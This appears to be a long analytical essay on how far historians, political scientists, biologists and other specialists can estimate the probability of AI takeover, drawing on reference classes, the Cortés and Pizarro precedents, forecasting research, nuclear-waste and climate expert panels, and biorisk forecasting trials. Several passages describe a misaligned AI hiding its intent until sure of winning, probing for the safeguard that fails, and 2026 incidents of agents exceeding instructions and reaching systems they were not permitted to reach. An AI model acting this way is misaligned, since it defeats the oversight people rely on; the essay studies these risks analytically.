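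Success rates also mean something different when the attacker is an AI. The rates for human attackers include many hasty and incompetent attempts. An AI that expected to be shut down after one failure might wait until it was nearly certain to succeed, so its few attempts would be much more dangerous than the average human one. A less patient AI might try early and fail, which would warn everybody.

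Copies of an AI system also cause a problem for estimates made by counting potential attackers and multiplying by the chance that each one attacks. This method works for people because one person's decision to attack usually tells us little about a stranger's, whereas copies of one system would tend to decide alike. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one attempt is about 9.5%. If 1,000 copies of an AI system share the same aims, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that those aims lead them to attack that year, the expected number of attempts is still 0.1, but the chance of any attempt is only 0.01%, and all 1,000 attempts would happen at once.

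### Reference classes built for AI

Another approach is to drop the human attacker and look for a reference class that includes powerful newcomers of any kind. Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the most thorough attempt. Freitas-Groff examines what past cases suggest about superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AGI means AI that can do a very wide range of mental work. He collects six reference classes, five of which give a figure for extinction over fifty years.

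| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measures | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Near 0–58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
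| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

Freitas-Groff takes a weighted average of the classes, giving the most weight to the species comparison, followed by the other alleged threats. Depending on how he combines them, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimates how much of humanity's resources AI would control, using classes such as the share of wealth and employment that governments and corporations hold. Those figures run from 5% to 60%. He concludes that AI control of much of the world is considerably more likely than extinction, though he adds that such control could in principle leave people better off.

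One of these numbers starts from the fact that about half of all megafauna species, meaning very large animals such as mammoths, died out soon after humans arrived. But Freitas-Groff notes that humans are only one of the intelligent species that have appeared, and that to his knowledge none of the others caused extinctions. He therefore divides the 50% by the number of species in the class, which gives 6.25% for the eight living species of great ape and 0.11% for the roughly 450 species of primate. The same extinction record produces estimates that differ by a factor of more than fifty, depending on which of our relatives he counts, and zoologists can't tell him which of them resemble a superhuman AI.

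The class of threatening inventions has a similar weakness, because no invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff begins with a standard prior, a starting assumption that he then updates with data. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, this prior gives the next invention a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) probability of causing one. The result is 6.3% with seven past inventions and 0.6% with 81, roughly the two ends of his range. An analyst who groups inventions into a few broad categories therefore gets a higher probability than one who lists them individually.

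Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. It contains oddities, such as an average of 30.5% for AI's future share of the economy, which is lower than his smallest estimate of that share, 34.3%. He responds to the complaint that each side can pick the class it likes by saying that the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. A high estimate, for example, depends on what humans did to other animals. That seems right, and it helps in understanding an argument, but it doesn't tell a specialist what estimate to give.

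Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, past economic transformations and deadly accidents as reference classes because none of them shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they regard as the main uncertainties. This objection is weaker for the later steps in a chain of estimates, because specialists who are told to assume that the AI exists don't have to estimate whether anyone will build it. But they still have to estimate whether people could stop it, and the objection still applies to that estimate because mammoths, unlike people, couldn't pass laws, cut the power or build other machines to help them.

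Freitas-Groff's averages also do not fit the later links in a chain of estimates. He assumes only that superhuman AI arrives, so some of his imagined futures contain AI that does what its developers want. A specialist estimating a later link has to assume that the AI is misaligned and, in Carlsmith's chain, that it has already done enormous damage. Using Freitas-Groff's averages there would count the possibility of a well-behaved AI twice, once in the earlier links and again in the average.

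### Cortés and Pizarro

A very different argument uses history to show that takeover by a small force is possible. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who put Carlsmith's disempowerment link at 95%, describes three European conquests of the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, by then with around 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
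- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology than their opponents but not overwhelmingly better, knew little about the places they invaded, and spent much of their time fighting one another. He credits them with unusual skill in strategy and diplomacy. He suggests that an AI with a comparable advantage might not need miraculous weapons. He imagines human factions with AI advisers defeating factions without them, and the advisers eventually taking charge.

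Several readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquest. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign. Kokotajlo responded by adding that such takeovers might happen only in times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long histories of the period and withdrew the qualification. Afonso's campaign matters to his case because it involved neither plague nor civil war.

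The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman partly supports Kokotajlo. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman disputes the common view that Europeans conquered other continents because of gunpowder, new tactics and stronger states, since the methods that had changed warfare in Europe were largely absent from the expeditions overseas. Like Kokotajlo, he puts more weight on local allies, but he puts even more on the Europeans' deference to powerful non-Western states. This weakens the Portuguese example, because the Portuguese held profitable ports while deferring to the great Asian empires, which still dominated the region. Kokotajlo does acknowledge that Afonso wanted ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them.

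Kokotajlo's three cases do not yield a base rate, and he doesn't offer one. He says he found Afonso by looking for a third story like the first two, and that kind of search doesn't reveal how many would-be conquerors failed. His reply is that the conquistadors had few failures, because there were no other Aztec or Inca empires to lose to. Even so, three successes can show only that a small force sometimes wins. A political scientist who had put the chance of that at practically zero should raise it after reading him, but he gives no indication of how far.

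The conquests are most useful as evidence of how people under attack behave. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without tens of thousands of people who hated Aztec rule and thought they were using him. Historians know a lot about such alliances, and divided societies would presumably still be divided if the outsider were a machine. On the attacker's side, Kokotajlo has to assume that the AI is cunning. He also notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have won audiences with emperors partly because they claimed to speak for a great king. A historian could only partly answer whether anyone would grant an AI such an audience, or whether it would need a human envoy.

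### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, no AI system had acted against people's wishes in ways that mattered outside a laboratory, but in 2026 several did. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond their instructions during safety tests and inside AI companies, and in some cases reached computer systems or people they were not supposed to reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the organisations that reported such an incident.

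These incidents are the first entries in a reference class of non-human actors, and they are better evidence about attackers than any number of coups because they show what actual AI systems do when an unauthorised route to a goal is open to them. Researchers can also put the same system back into the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, as the Institute has already done with its own incident. Historians cannot do this with events such as the fall of the Aztec capital. Researchers can therefore test what deters an AI, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

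Estimating the probability of takeover from these incidents is harder. If someone listed thirty incidents, none of which led to a catastrophe, Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions would give the thirty-first a 1.6% probability (0.5 ÷ 31) of leading to one. But that figure depends only on the prior and the length of the list, and the length depends on what counts as an incident. Companies may not notice or report every case, and some of the known ones happened in tests where researchers had deliberately removed safeguards. Estimating how often agents misbehave would also require knowing how many times they had the chance to but followed instructions.

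AI systems also change quickly. A scholar of coups can pool cases from 1950 and 2000 because the abilities of the officers who plot them changed little in between. An AI agent from early 2026 may be a poor guide to one released a year later, which might behave better or might only be better at recognising a test. All the incidents so far also involve systems that people were able to stop. If a much more capable AI would be harder to stop, these incidents don't include the kind of system that contributes most to the probability of takeover.

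For now, the incidents are mainly evidence about an earlier step in the chain, whether deployed systems will seek power or resources without permission. A political scientist asked about later steps could reasonably use the incidents to infer what the opponent would be like, but would then have to ask an AI researcher how much that is likely to change.

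## How have specialists fared with other conditions nobody had seen?

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly professionals can judge, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who judge remarkably well. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s about when to trust intuition.

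### Regularity and feedback

Some nurses in newborn intensive care notice a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. Their patients give them reliable cues, and they soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers have no such cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein call both stock picking and long-term political forecasting "zero-validity environments".

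The later steps in a chain of AI risk estimates offer little regularity or feedback. Specialists have no past cases to draw cues from, and any correction may come too late to learn from. A political scientist who puts the chance of human disempowerment by 2070 at 5% may wait decades for feedback, and if disempowerment happens, there may be no one left to correct the estimate.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was infecting them. He felt their tongues to check for the disease and didn't wash his hands between patients. An AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning would mislead its observers differently, because each year without incident would seem to confirm that it was safe.

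Specialists can still be reliable about parts of a link. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some of their tasks and little at others. Auditors, for example, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A virologist has had plenty of feedback about how often experiments fail, but none about whether an AI would attempt one. Neither the virologist nor anyone else can easily see where the skill stops, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide.

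Their paper is about intuition, however, and a scholar asked about an AI takeover would presumably work through the problem carefully. That might succeed where intuition fails, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from forecasts that researchers have collected and scored.

### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published as a book in 2005, took almost twenty years. It collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election.

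The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance. They did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past would continue, and much worse than sophisticated statistical models. Forecasting in their own field made little difference to their accuracy.

People often overstate this result by citing it as proof that experts know nothing. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, but Collins notes that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The questions were hard, and their fixed options ruled out absurd answers that an expert would have known to avoid. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts were anonymous and weren't competing publicly, so the study didn't measure what they could do at their best.

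A later forecasting tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2013, was more encouraging. Across more than 200 questions, the best methods of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Politics is evidently somewhat predictable over short periods. But the tournament could score only events settled within a couple of years, in a world that still had the usual political actors.

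When events surprised the experts he studied, Tetlock compared how far they changed their minds with how far their own earlier probabilities implied they should. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, moved about 59% of the required distance. Hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, moved 19%. Assuming that a misaligned AI exists is rather like imagining a surprise, so specialists may well update too little when they estimate risk on that premise.

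Tetlock also asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When he split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results and economic downturns, the average total rose to 1.58. For the foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, it rose to 2.09. Making them adjust their figures to total 1 only partly corrected the problem, and their accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level.

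Carlsmith worries that adding consecutive steps lowers the total, but the extra detail here consists of alternative routes, which have the opposite effect. If a political scientist separately estimated the chances of takeover by coup, blackmail, cyberattack and engineered disease and then added them, the total could easily be too high.

### Social scientists in a pandemic

Tetlock's experts were mostly forecasting the kind of world they had studied. Social scientists faced a harder test during the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative recruited 86 teams to forecast up to twelve measures of American society, month by month for a year (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial bias. Every team received 39 months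 of past data.

The organisers compared the teams with three simple models: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from recent values and adds changes like past ones. The teams beat all three on only one measure, people's openly stated stereotypes about women and careers. They were more accurate than a sample of 802 members of the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

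In a second round in the autumn, 120 teams, some of them returning, forecast the next six months. They had six more months of data and beat all three models on five measures. The results don't support the idea that they improved because the forecast period was shorter, since teams in the first round had made larger errors about the nearer six months than about the later six.

A better comparison is between forecasts for the same months, November 2020 to April 2021, by teams that took part in both rounds. Their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99, on a scale where 1 is the typical error in the earlier data from assuming that each month would be like the one before. The difference was that by autumn they had seen how Americans were behaving in a pandemic.

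Theories about infectious disease and social isolation already existed in spring 2020, and the organisers chose the measures partly because those theories seemed relevant. Yet first-round teams that used only theory or intuition did no better than the public, while teams that also used past data did better. Being confident didn't help, but having published research on a topic helped slightly, which is some support for asking specialists.

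The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that a once-in-a-century health crisis may have been an unfairly hard test. But it may have been easier than answering questions about AI takeover, because the teams were already living through the pandemic when they made their first forecasts, and they were forecasting the attitudes of the same people they had always studied. A specialist on coups who is told to assume a misaligned AI has neither advantage.

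### Nuclear waste over 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores waste from American nuclear weapons programmes 655 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. Its designers had to consider whether it would stay safe for 10,000 years, and their main worry was that people who had forgotten about the waste would drill or dig into it. Sandia National Laboratories asked sixteen specialists to estimate the chances of that (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991, *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*).

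The exercise was quite similar to a multidisciplinary estimate of AI risk. The specialists worked in four teams of four, each with a mix of disciplines. The Boston team, for example, had a futures researcher, a lawyer, a sociologist and a physicist. The specialists toured the site, received training in probability, and had two months to study the problem. Each team then described possible future societies and estimated how likely intrusion would be in each.

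The Southwest team estimated a 99.9% chance that the United States would eventually lose political control of the area. Assuming this happened, the team considered three paths for technology. Its members' average estimates were as follows.

| Future of technology | Probability of this future | Probability of intrusion in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps advancing | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0.95% |
| Keeps declining | 8.75% | 11.3% | 0.99% |
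| People lose it and later regain it | 43.75% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| Total | | | 8.0% |

Most of the danger came from the third future, in which people would forget about the waste and then recover the ability to drill. The members' individual totals ranged from 3% to 22%, which Hora and colleagues considered modest disagreement for this type of exercise. Another team, Washington A, had the same assignment but imagined different futures, and it estimated about 41%. Hora and colleagues declined to combine the teams' results because the teams had defined intrusion differently, which also explains some of the fivefold gap.

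One member of Washington A first put the overall chance of intrusion at 7%, but the analysts got 70% when they calculated it from his answers to narrower questions. In his overall estimate he had expected people to keep active control of the site for a long time, while in the narrower answers he had assumed there was none. The discrepancy came from this change of premise rather than a change in his view of the danger, and the analysts could see it only because they had asked for the probability both ways.

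His colleagues also disagreed with him about how long control would last. If society continued much as it was, he thought control had a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, while the other three thought it had at most about a 3% chance. Nobody had ever guarded nuclear waste for that long, so the team could not look up the answer, even though historians and political scientists know a great deal about how long governments last.

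Sandia wanted the probabilities for the repository's safety analysis. The US Department of Energy chose to base its intrusion rate on expert judgment of this kind, according to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*. Neill objected in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment* that the department's 1992 assessment had underestimated releases of radioactive material, partly because of "improperly elicited" intrusion probabilities.

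The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later dealt with the problem through a rule, published in the *Federal Register* in February 1996, that specified which assumptions the department should use. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, analysts base the future drilling rate on the previous 100 years of drilling in the surrounding Delaware Basin. Another part of the rule, reproduced by Wallace (1996), sets the chance of mining at one in 100 per century. EPA's *CCA CARD 33* (1998) records that the department assumed drilling would continue for the whole 10,000 years. Two of Sandia's teams had expected drilling for resources to stop after roughly 300 to 500 years.

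The rule gives everyone the same drilling rate to work with, so a safety analysis can proceed without anyone having to believe that people in the year 7000 will drill as often as twentieth-century oil companies did. A regulator could also choose a number for AI takeover, but there are no past takeovers from which to calculate it.

Hora and colleagues thought the panels' qualitative findings were perhaps their most valuable contribution. The teams came up with more ways of breaching the repository than planners had considered, including damage from nearby dams and explosions. Two teams suggested considering no warning markers, in case markers attracted curious people. A later panel took the opposite view, and Trauth's *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* lists as its first principle that the site must be marked. Specialists in coups or epidemics might likewise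 be more useful for working out how an AI takeover could happen, and what might prevent it, than for estimating its probability.

### Warming beyond the modern record

Climate scientists have also estimated what would happen under conditions that nobody has observed. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler and colleagues (2009) questioned 43 scientists about five possible major changes, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. They asked the scientists to assume a given range of warming and state a lower and an upper probability for each change, rather than a single precise figure.

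Their answers were very uncertain, but Kriegler and colleagues could still calculate cautious minimums. The chance of at least one of the five events was at least 16% for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the level of the year 2000, and at least 56% for warming above 4 °C. They also asked how one event would change the probability of another, which anyone estimating a chain of AI risks would also need to know. Economists have since used the answers to study how the risk of tipping points should affect carbon taxes.

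In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2100. For warming of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, the combined median was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5 °C, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used these results in high-end projections that it labelled "low confidence". A coastal engineer can still use such a range, because it covers a measurable quantity and the two temperatures describe the assumed conditions fairly well.

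### Testing the experts first

Bamber and colleagues gave some specialists more weight than others, using the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method. Experts first answer questions from their field whose answers only the organisers know. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which should, in their judgement, have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

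These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert with 20 test questions, we would expect about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in them. Suppose one expert's results are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and an overconfident colleague, whose ranges are too narrow, gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's calibration score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

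score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there. χ² is a random variable that follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first expert scores about 0.83 and the overconfident colleague about 0.00014. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving ranges wide enough to cover everything. The overconfident expert's ranges would have to be thousands of times more informative to make up the difference, so the method would give that expert almost no weight.

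The method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. Organisers can test glaciologists on measurements of ice loss that they haven't seen. For AI takeover, they might ask what share of coup attempts in the 1970s succeeded, or how often AI agents in a particular safety test used passwords they weren't supposed to have. Someone could know enough about human plotters and present-day AI to answer both very well, and still be poor at judging how a much more capable AI would fare against a government. No question with a known answer tests that judgment directly. Forecasts of how much AI improves people's laboratory work come somewhat closer, since experiments can show who was right, but humans still do the work.

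### Ice does not look for the gap

Glaciologists also have the advantage that ice in a much warmer world would melt, flow and fracture according to the same physics as ice today. They have some evidence from the distant past, including a warm period about 125,000 years ago when the sea was several metres higher. They may be badly wrong about which process will matter most, and their wide ranges reflect that. But they don't have to predict how ice would try to get around people's defences, as a misaligned AI might.

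A misaligned AI might search for the safeguard that fails. If a guard forgets to lock one of a building's ten doors, a visitor who tries one door at random has a 10% chance of getting in, but a burglar who can quietly try all ten will always get in. The guard's record of locking 90% of doors is therefore a very bad predictor of the burglar's success, even though it predicts the visitor's well.

The future drillers at WIPP are human, though their societies could be very strange. Sandia asked only about inadvertent intrusion, so by definition the drillers would not be trying to reach the waste. A specialist who estimates the risk of an AI takeover from how often existing safeguards fail may likewise be assuming that the AI is not trying to get past those safeguards.

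Defenders can adapt as well, of course, so the probability of takeover would depend partly on which side found the unlocked door first.

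## How accurate have biologists been about the effects of AI?

Biologists have already answered questions about AI that resemble the later steps in a chain of events, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity (preventing harm from dangerous pathogens) how likely people were to cause a large epidemic, and how that probability would change if AI systems reached particular levels of skill. In a second study, the institute compared specialists' predictions with the results of a laboratory trial.

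### A premise that came true early

The first study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, came out in July 2025. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) Its panel had 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of them knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity. The generalists had strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

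Everyone estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then described thirteen capabilities that AI might gain and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the generalists gave similar answers.

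This premise was much more precise than "a misaligned, highly capable AI". According to a memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts were to assume that AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. They therefore knew what the AI could do and when. We can also check whether the two medians are consistent. If p is the probability of the premise and r is the risk of an epidemic without it, then

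0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Because r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. If r were 0.2%, p would be about 8%. Anyone who held both medians must have thought the premise unlikely, which fits the fact that most of the experts expected AI to reach the levels in question between 2030 and 2040.

They were wrong about that. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried the test on AI models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. This was almost a year before the date in the question, and about five years or more before most of the panel expected it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight sets of biology questions and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a text-only version of the same test.

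That was a mistake about AI, and the generalists made it too. If each discipline estimated its own part of the chain, AI researchers would estimate p, so the mistake doesn't count directly against asking biologists for the 1.5% figure. But these experts were estimating how AI would affect their own field, and their understanding of AI was already out of date.

Another of the experts' answers gives reason to doubt the 1.5% figure, which was for an AI that does well on a test. On the premise that AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The difference between the two figures may well be noise, but it is odd that the second isn't much higher, since a world in which half of all untrained people could make influenza sounds far more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took each premise as a general sign of dangerous AI and gave less thought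 to exactly what it described.

They did think the risk would fall sharply, from 1.25% to 0.4%, if AI companies stopped users from getting round their models' safety measures and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### A trial of 153 novices

Nobody can check these risk estimates until 2028 is over, and even then the check will be very weak, because a year without a large human-caused epidemic is 99.7% likely if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%. The second study also included questions that an experiment could answer within months.

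Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how AI affects biological work, ran the experiment in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

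For eight weeks, the participants worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, on basic tasks that together resemble making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the work didn't know who had used AI.

Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

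Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts for the main measure and the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
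|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Everyone overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the least accurate.

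### Errors about novices and errors about AI

The virologists overestimated the success rate with AI by about 35 percentage points. About two-thirds of that error, 23 points, came from overestimating unaided novices. The virologists expected 30% of them to succeed, but only 6.6% did. The other 11 or so points came from expecting AI to help, when the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. The superforecasters' estimate with AI was nearly 11 points too high. Almost all of that error was about AI's effect, since only 1.4 points came from overestimating unaided novices.

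The virologists and the superforecasters expected similar improvements from AI, of 10 and 8 points respectively. The similarity doesn't extend to the other specialists. When Parry and colleagues combined the virologists with the biosecurity experts, the medians were 20% and 40%, a gap of 20 points.

Virologists' experience may not have prepared them well to judge how often the trial's participants would fail. The beginners they know are mostly students with a supervisor nearby and a protocol that already works in that laboratory, and the participants had neither. Virologists may have had years of feedback about supervised novices and almost none about people working alone, which would be an example of the uneven expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe.

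Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but they still misjudged how hard the tasks would be. Two of the three core tasks proved much harder than they expected. The third, growing human cells, proved easier. Among the participants without AI, 55% managed it, even though biologists often describe it as a skill that people have to learn from a mentor.

The individual results also show that multiplying the overall success rates for each step can underestimate how many people complete them all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates without AI of 55%, 18% and 12% for the three core tasks. Their product is 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. A person who succeeds at one task is more likely than average to succeed at the next, and participants could attempt the last task only after passing the cell-growing one.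 The calculation should therefore use each task's success rate among people who have already succeeded at the earlier tasks. Using the overall rates gives less than a fifth of the actual figure.

The ranking of the forecasters changes if we compare ratios. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists' forecast was very close to this estimate, although the range also includes a doubling.

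The virologists' ratio looks good for an analyst who multiplies the historical rate of human attacks by the uplift from AI. But their forecasts of the success rates themselves would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how many untrained people could do the work at all.

### How much a single trial can settle

The trial had only nine successes among 153 people, so it gives much better evidence about the success rates than about the effect of AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, we would expect about 12 of the 77 people in the AI group to succeed. The chance of four or fewer succeeding would be about 0.4%, so the forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. But Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

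Some of Hong and colleagues' other results do point to a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

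The differences between groups of forecasters are also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups don't really differ) was 0.065 for the forecast with AI and 0.179 for the forecast without it. For superforecasters against all the domain specialists, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In more than three-quarters of the samples the researchers drew by repeatedly resampling the forecasters, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest.

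There is some further evidence that the virologists forecast poorly. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and none of the fifteen most accurate people was a virologist. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. If fifteen of the 77 people were chosen at random, the chance of including no virologists would be only about 1.5%. However, all twelve questions concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so anyone who expected novices to do badly was likely to score well on most of them. If the novices had been unusually capable, the virologists might have come first. Parry and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of biology.

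### From the laboratory to the epidemic

Forecasting the trial was only a step towards estimating the risk of an epidemic, which is what matters for policy. The same 77 people estimated the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The fifteen people who were most accurate about the trial had a median of 0.18%. Most of the disagreement about epidemics must therefore be about something other than the ability of novices, perhaps how many people would try to cause one.

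Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In a personal post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial calls this kind of revision helpful for decision-making. The researcher also says the trial helped establish a baseline for novices' ability, which had been a major point of disagreement.

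Parry and colleagues also asked for the risk at several assumed results of a repeat trial in 2026, instead of a single number. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. These figures lie close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 percentage points for each 1% of the AI group that succeeds

With a 50% success rate, for example, the formula gives 1.2%. The forecasters may have attributed a risk of about 0.2% to causes that have little to do with novices, such as laboratory accidents or skilled attackers, and added a risk that grows with the number of novices who can do the work. But each median may come from a different person, so possibly no individual forecaster reasoned this way.

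The actual result seems to have changed people's forecasts less than an imagined one did. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about 22 points more than actually did, yet the result lowered the median risk estimate by only 0.1 percentage points. In the imagined trial, a difference of 20 points changed the estimate by 0.4 percentage points. Tetlock's political experts also adjusted their forecasts too little after surprises, but the forecasters here had some reason to, because the real trial used models from 2025 and the imagined one used models from 2026, which would presumably be a better guide to the risk in 2028.

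### Do the two studies fit together?

In the first study, the median expert put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. Active Site approached the institute about the second study in August 2025, at least four months after o3 had matched that team. If specialists had kept to the first study's answer, their estimate should by then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%, but the second panel's median was still 0.3%.

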